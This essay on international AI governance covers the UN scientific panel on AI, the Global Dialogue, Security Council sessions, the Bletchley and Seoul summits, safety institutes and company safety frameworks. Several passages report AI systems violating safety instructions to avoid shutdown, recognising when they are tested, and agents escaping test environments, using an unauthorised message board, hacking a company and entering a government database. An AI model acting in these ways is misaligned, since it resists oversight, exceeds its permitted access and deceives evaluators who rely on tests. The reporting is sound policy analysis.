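The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out how members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are chosen. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General recommends a list of 40 people and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates have to disclose conflicts of interest. Members serve as individuals and choose two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

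More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, as chairs. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, which Oweke sees as a threat to the panel's independence. But excluding them would have left the panel with less expertise on frontier models, much of which is inside such companies.

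The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members may summarise research, say where scientists disagree and describe what different policies might achieve, but they may not tell governments which policy to adopt. The IPCC works under a similar restriction, though the two bodies differ a good deal in other ways.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time between main assessments | Six to seven years | One year, with shorter thematic briefs in between |
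| Governments' role in the text | Help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers | No approval of the text; they can question the chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year |
| Who sets the working rules | All member states, meeting as a plenary | The resolution does not say |
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |

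The annual cycle suits AI much better than the three-year one that Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2019, but it leaves outside scientists less time to check drafts. Governments do not approve the text, so none has committed itself to the findings. They do approve IPCC summaries line by line, a laborious process that makes the result harder for them to disown.

Funding is another weak point. The resolution tells the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN has to disclose. GPAI had struggled with similarly uncertain funding.

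### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. No country had asked for a vote on the resolution that created the panel, but the United States demanded one on the list of members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour.

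According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate objected to the names and also called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who Ukraine said held a senior post at a state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The British delegate asked the members to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules, which the resolution had not required.

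The vote shows that the UN can act on AI without American consent, at least when the action demands little. The panel depends on published research and what companies choose to disclose, and most leading companies are American. If the US government is hostile, the panel can still write reports, but it is less likely to get information that isn't already public.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do.

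In its discussion of frontier models, the panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a good test result may not show how they behave elsewhere. The panel also noted that leading developers set their own risk thresholds and that no standard external check exists for them. It concluded that without independent assessment of the kind that medicines and aircraft go through, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

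That last sentence comes close to a recommendation, as do others. For instance, the panel wrote that national and regional safety institutes "may help" countries to build expertise. Such wording leaves little doubt about the direction the members favour, without breaking the rule against prescribing policy.

Much of the report is about how unevenly AI is distributed. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It adds that most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so even countries that take part in the discussions often rely on what others tell them.

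The members also acknowledged that they did not know whether AI's effect on individual tasks would raise productivity across economies, or how much AI increases the risk that a terrorist group could start a pandemic. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. The dilemma is real, but governments cannot determine from it alone which precautions are worth taking.

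Specialists would have found little new in the section on safety, which relies partly on the International AI Safety Report, also chaired by Bengio. The UN panel's contribution is the range of people behind the findings. Experts from China, Russia, India, Nigeria and the United States reached what the report calls "broad consensus" on a text that discusses loss of control over AI. A government that distrusts Western institutions will find this text harder to dismiss than a report commissioned in London.

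The thematic briefs may prove more useful than the annual report, because they can respond to events. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel had published an account of the incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September. No earlier UN body on AI had worked nearly as fast.

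### What the first Global Dialogue settled

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. By either count, most of the world's governments took part, and more than 60 ministers attended.

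The Dialogue settled very little, but it was not set up to settle much. Under the 2025 resolution, it meets for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share experience, and its written product is a summary by the two chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In their summary, published in September, the chairs reported shared concern about unequal access to AI, the protection of children and human rights, and the need for computing power and skills in poorer countries. They also recorded that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what a treaty would have to settle.

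Human rights was one of the subjects that divided the meeting. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay said that AI should rest on international human rights law. The EJIL: Talk! article found no reference to human rights in the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China, or in the statements of Türkiye and Japan. It also found few ideas about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace. According to the article, access to the technology was the only subject on which the Dialogue could produce real commitments.

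The consultations beforehand had pointed the same way. In more than 1,500 written submissions, governments put capacity-building first, while most companies, academics and civil-society groups put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. The governments' priority is understandable, since the immediate problem for most of them is a lack of advanced AI. But a forum in which every state has an equal voice will therefore probably spend most of its time on access and leave frontier safety to the few countries with frontier developers.

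The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

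### Frontier AI at the Security Council

The Security Council had discussed AI several times since Britain called the first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023. Its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that the Council had a role because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

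Four guests from outside government spoke, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each wanted:

- **Yoshua Bengio** asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
- **Sam Altman**, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing warnings about new threats.
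- **Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
- **Clément Delangue**, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents had done. He warned against leaving powerful AI to a few companies and countries.

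All four favoured more disclosure of incidents, which makes it a good candidate for a first agreement. The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, who had insisted in 2020 that GPAI would not make policy, now spoke for the United States as a White House science adviser and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*), while France called for common rules within the UN. China is not opposed to international oversight in a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

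There is reason to doubt that China's openness to UN oversight is entirely sincere. China risks little by supporting oversight that the United States is certain to block, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that China also wants to build its own institutional structure. The two countries have nevertheless reached a narrow deal on AI incidents outside the UN, which suggests that the American objection to the UN as a forum may be a bigger obstacle there than the subject itself.

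### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and hold the companies that build them to account.

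This is the most specific request a Secretary-General has made on advanced AI, and much of it resembles what Altman and Amodei had asked for in September. But Guterres cannot compel governments to act, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them. The timetable is also very short by UN standards, since governments took eleven months just to settle the terms of a panel and an annual meeting. The compact's review in September 2027 is the obvious occasion for an agreement, and anything ready by then will most likely be a short statement of common aims.

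### Universal membership and its price

Supporters of the UN route argue that everyone should have a say in the rules for a technology that affects them. The OECD, the G7 and GPAI all left out China and most developing countries, and a government has little reason to enforce standards it had no part in writing. In Newswav's *UN leaders are concerned about AI's potential harms*, Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London research institute, called the panel and the Dialogue "by far the world's most globally inclusive approach to governing AI". More than half of the written suggestions for the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. AI has also become a common topic in the Assembly's annual debate, where 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

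Critics reply that a text every state can accept will have very little substance, and the record mostly supports them. The weapons principles contain no definitions, the UNESCO recommendation has no means of enforcement, and the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue excludes military uses and does not settle the panel's working rules. The UN's strongest statements on frontier AI have come from the panel and the Secretary-General, who did not need governments to approve their wording.

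Still, the UN's habit of seeking consensus explains only part of its weakness. The General Assembly can outvote a reluctant state, as it did when it appointed the panel, and a demanding resolution on frontier models might well win a large majority. But it would have no force in the United States, where most of those models come from, even if other members considered it legitimate. A smaller group without the United States would have the same problem. The UN's wide membership therefore seems more useful at present for spreading knowledge and building support than for restraining developers.

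Even that role is not secure. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly can decide at the 2027 review whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue in their present form.

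## Bletchley 2023: how the first safety summit was assembled and what it produced

The British government announced a summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, less than five months later. Guterres, by comparison, took more than three years to appoint the UN's advisory body on AI. As the sole host, Britain could choose the subject and the guests, and it did not ask anyone to accept binding rules.

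### Who proposed the summit

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, a House of Lords committee suggested holding a summit in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI, but nothing came of it at the time. As late as March 2023, ministers thought it premature to regulate the large models behind chatbots, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the research centre that Dafoe once directed.

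In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Accounts differ on who raised the idea of a summit. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives argued that Britain could lead one. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the dangers of AI and invited them to a summit that his government was already planning. The difference matters because critics later accused the companies of shaping the event. Both accounts may be partly true, since the executives could have encouraged a plan that officials already had.

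Public warnings also played a part. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives signed it. The UK government referred to this warning a week later in its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and also promised to build on talks at the G7, the OECD and GPAI.

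The government also used the same announcement partly to promote Britain. It gave the size of the country's AI industry, said leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act faster, and welcomed the American company Palantir's decision to base its European AI work there. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", although his government had no plans to regulate frontier models itself. In a speech a week before the summit, he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

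### Why it covered only frontier AI

Organisers published five objectives on 4 September. They wanted a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for individual companies, joint research on testing models, and examples of AI being used for good.

The summit concentrated on two kinds of risk, which the UK government explained in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). One was misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that do not share human values and intentions. The summit also covered a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities, since the riskiest AI might not be general-purpose.

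The government gave two reasons for this narrow scope. First, much more powerful models might appear soon, and even their developers found it hard to predict what the models would be able to do. Second, other bodies, including the OECD, GPAI and the Council of Europe, were already working on misinformation, discrimination and the automation of jobs, and the summit should not duplicate their work. The narrow scope was sensible for a two-day meeting, but it relied on the older processes to deal with those problems, and neither the OECD nor GPAI could require a company to do anything.

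### The invitation to China

The government deliberately kept the guest list small, planning for about 100 participants. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, blamed the size of the venue for the limit, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. About 150 people came. Some important guests were slow to accept, and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, confirmed only a week before, according to the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank.

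China was the most disputed guest. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation (Chatham House, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*, 2023). She was "deeply disturbed" by it, and critics compared the government's approach to appeasement (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, 2023). Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. They were also unsure whether China would come, and the deputy prime minister confirmed only on 26 October that it had accepted.

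China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Her department had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China two weeks earlier. Wu told the meeting that every nation had the right to develop and use AI, and he defended releasing models openly. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to the chip restrictions. In Henshall (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, he warned against concluding that the two countries were coming together on AI.

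Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, despite poor relations. But both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and the treaty mainly restrained other countries, whereas an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves.

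In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought China would never agree to anything, and that both were wrong. China did sign the declaration, but it took no part in the understanding on testing models that "like-minded" governments reached the next day.

### Civil society and poorer countries

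Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations. They complained of a "closed door event" that concentrated on remote dangers while the companies building the systems helped to write the rules. They wanted ministers to discuss harms that were already happening, such as algorithms that dismiss workers or unfairly profile loan applicants. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) contains the main passages of the letter and was published by Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the letter.

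The organisers replied that places were limited and that they had consulted widely beforehand. A summary of those consultations, also called *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), reported 24 events, some of them held with the Royal Society, the British Academy and other national institutions. Ministers attended most of the events. Hundreds of people and organisations took part, in person or online, and many raised the same concerns as those in the letter.

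This answered a complaint about consultation, but the letter had asked for an equal seat at the table. The organisers could hardly have left out the companies, which owned the models that governments wanted to examine. But the organisers could have invited a few more unions and human-rights groups, especially as they exceeded their limit of 100.

The consultations did even less for poorer countries, since their stated purpose was to hear "domestic voices". Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries at the summit. Brazil, India, Indonesia and the Philippines also took part, making the meeting broader than the G7 but much narrower than the UN. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. This funding supported the use of AI but gave most African governments no say in what the summit decided.

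### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined them in October 2024. In the declaration's most important passage, the signatories said that the abilities of the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Sunak had been pressing other governments for at least two weeks to accept the word "catastrophic", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023).

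The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) traces the danger from AI to deliberate misuse and to problems in keeping AI in line with human intentions. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. This was a real change in what governments were willing to say together, because the OECD principles had spread responsibility among all "AI actors" and did not mention frontier models. The declaration was also the first common statement on the subject that all the leading AI countries had signed.

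The governments promised to do much less. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and each could decide what was appropriate. They would develop their own policies according to national circumstances, support a network of scientific research and meet again in 2024. The declaration only "encouraged" companies to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities.

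No government committed to pass a law, license developers or stop a dangerous model from going on sale. The declaration set no risk threshold and created no body to check what signatories did. Signatories also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach, the British government's term for its light regulation. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, timed to coincide with the summit, was stricter. It required American developers to report their training runs and safety tests for systems more advanced than any that then existed.

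Participants did discuss tougher measures. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several that they left for later meetings:

- turning voluntary commitments into law
- presuming some models dangerous until their developers prove them safe
- letting governments test models early in training, before they are finished
- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure

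The summary does not record who proposed or opposed these measures, so it is hard to tell how close any measure came to being agreed.

### The two safety institutes

The British government used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a £100 million taskforce it had set up that spring. Raimondo announced an American institute at the same meeting, and Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) took this as a sign that the United States would not leave the leading role to Britain. The two institutes became the first members of a wider network of AI safety institutes.

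### The understanding on testing

On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies reached an understanding. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

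Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would test new models together before release, and the chair's summary called this an agreement to "state-led testing". The parties accepted weaker wording in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which they "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. Governments acknowledged a growing role in seeing that frontier models developed in their own countries received external testing before and after release. They would try to share the results with other countries where the models would be available.

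The understanding did not specify which models a company had to submit, how long before release, or how much access testers would get. Nor did it prevent a company from releasing a model that did badly in testing. Because each government was responsible for developers in its own country, Britain had no special claim on the American models it most wanted to test.

In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what this meant. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The companies refused because weights are their most valuable property and other governments might make the same demand. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could do most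 of their tests through an ordinary chat interface.

That left a risk that the companies would watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and testers would not have to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, they could ask for the same kind of detailed help with a harmless one.

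### Whether the companies kept to it

In May 2024 a committee of MPs was "concerned" by suggestions that the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had been unable to get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. But the institute said that month that it had seen "real engagement" from leading companies, which it did not name.

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. TIME identified the three as Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini test said it had found no significant new risks. These tests do not show that the three companies submitted every important model before release. The British government was still trying to secure access agreements with developers in January, according to the law firm Wiggin.

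Critics got their best example in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the institute test it. In August, the campaign group PauseAI organised a protest letter whose signatories included a former British defence secretary. Google DeepMind said it had shared the model with the institute, which must have been after the release. The text of the Bletchley understanding was so loose that it is debatable whether Google broke it, but releasing the model before the institute could test it was plainly not what Sunak had described.

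Cooperation has since improved in at least some cases. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept the model from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports recent agreements on prerelease access with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not list Meta, Mistral AI or xAI, which were also at Bletchley.

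Access is only part of what matters, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a test changed a model. The institute often withholds its results and does not say how companies responded, to protect security and intellectual property. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out all risks, and that in a purely voluntary system the need to keep good relations with the companies was hard to avoid. That need gives the institute a reason to be lenient, though there is no evidence that it has been.

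The government said in January 2025 that it would put the institute on a legal footing, but testing was still voluntary that October, when the minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). In July 2026 the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of cybersecurity tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no harm outside the tests. Narayan afterwards defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

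### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on the abilities and risks of frontier AI. Sunak had proposed the report a week earlier and said it was inspired by the IPCC, which had also inspired the Canadian and French plan of 2018. This time governments agreed within days. The request was easier to meet, because Britain would provide the secretariat and each government only had to nominate one expert.

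Britain chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. He had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and sat on a UN scientific advisory board. The mandate, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), required him and a group of academics to summarise existing research without doing any of their own or making policy recommendations.

Governments comment on the report through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the interim edition, 30 countries, the European Union and the UN each nominated a member. The panel advised on its scope and later commented on the full draft, but the writers had the final say over the content and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. Many members were scientists, such as China's Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Others were officials, including the American member, who worked for the Department of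 Commerce.

The arrangement protects the writers from governments that want to soften a finding. But no government has to approve the text, as with the UN panel's reports, and the interim edition carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of any government that had supported it.

| Edition | Published | Experts involved | Summit that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul |
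| First full edition | January 2025 | 96 | Paris |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | More than 100 | New Delhi |

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented its interim edition as the beginning of a longer process. The contributors agreed that general-purpose AI was advancing quickly by many measures, and that every technical method for assessing or reducing its risks had limitations. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They also disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI, and the report included a section for differing views.

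The report soon became broader than the summit that commissioned it. Its mandate was "narrowly defined" around frontier risks, but the interim edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright, jobs, the environment and the gap between rich and poor countries. Bengio credited the advisory panel with broadening it. Six months after the summit, its scientists had therefore brought into the Bletchley process some of the subjects that the open letter had accused Sunak of neglecting.

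The clearest use of the report so far is by another group of experts, the UN's scientific panel, which drew on it for its own safety findings. The panel's "evidence dilemma" had already appeared in the report's first full edition. It is harder to find a government that changed a law or safety rule because of the report. Such influence is hard to trace because the report cannot make recommendations, so an official can use its evidence without adopting any recognisable proposal.

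Governments have valued the report enough to keep it going, but it still has no permanent institution behind it. When the first full edition came out, Britain had agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term host, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

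## Seoul 2024: company commitments, risk thresholds and safety institutes

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. At Bletchley, governments had only encouraged AI companies to be open about how they would handle dangerous capabilities. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their plans and to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Ministers said they would try to work out how much risk from a frontier model was too much. A smaller group of leaders agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network.

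| Text | Who agreed to it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies at first, 20 by 2025 | Zhipu.ai signed at the start; 01.AI and Minimax joined later |
| Seoul Declaration and its annexed statement on safety science, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union | Attended but did not sign |

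The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all the government texts. The ten countries in the Seoul Declaration are the same ten that joined the understanding on testing at Bletchley. The ministers' statement adds 17 more, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so its absence from both the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement at Seoul was a step back. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions in Seoul. The promise to promote "democratic values" in the leaders' declaration may have put China off that text, but it cannot explain China's absence from the ministers' statement, which has no such phrase.

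### What the companies promised

The original 16 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Their commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives in full, have eight parts. The companies would:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
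2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close each model was to them
3. explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds
4. set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this
6. give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to carry it out
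7. tell the public how they were doing so, and share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments
8. explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks and the company's plans

Each company also had to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

The fourth promise went well beyond the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code, neither of which sets a point at which a company should abandon a model. But its force depended on the thresholds, which each company would choose for itself, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company could also change its approach to any of the eight promises if it publicly explained why, and no one was responsible for ruling on whether it had broken them.

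Most safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and so enable many more people to produce them.

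METR, an American research group that tests AI models, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. These three companies were therefore agreeing to something they already did, while the other signatories would have more to do.

Earlier voluntary promises already gave reason for caution. In late April 2024, three of four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

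### Who published a framework

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 companies had not fully met the pledge. It gave six of them an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. By March only six of the original 16 lacked a framework, so some of the ten must have published frameworks that fell short of the pledge or missed the deadline by only a few weeks.

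The deadline seems to have worked for companies that were willing to publish. METR counted twelve frameworks by March 2025. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counted twelve or more, over half of them published that year. Together, these counts suggest that at least seven companies published in roughly the first three months of 2025, around the time of the summit. METR still counted twelve in December.

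The number of signatories had meanwhile risen to 20 with the addition of 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA. Of these four, only Magic and NVIDIA have published a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the government was still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

Counts of the companies that never published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul range from six to eight. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the total at eight and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories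 had published anything.

According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), 17 Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary commitments in 2024, which included defining "realistic safety risk baselines". Such a baseline could serve the same purpose as a Seoul threshold, but outsiders cannot judge it unless the company publishes it.

### How specific the frameworks are

All twelve published frameworks scored low in Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a simpler comparison of which elements each framework contained in December 2025.

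| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Sets capability thresholds | Says when it would halt deployment | Says when it would halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (before its 2026 revision) | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
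| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

The fourth Seoul promise calls for all three of these elements, but only six of the 20 signatories had them all at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, and Stelling and her co-authors describe their criteria as aspirational. They work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write the framework that came third. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies have already accepted. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

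The frameworks were weakest in the areas where an outsider would most need precision. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Almost none had a process for finding kinds of danger not listed in advance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, but the company rejects the risk of autonomous AI on the grounds that research on it is immature.

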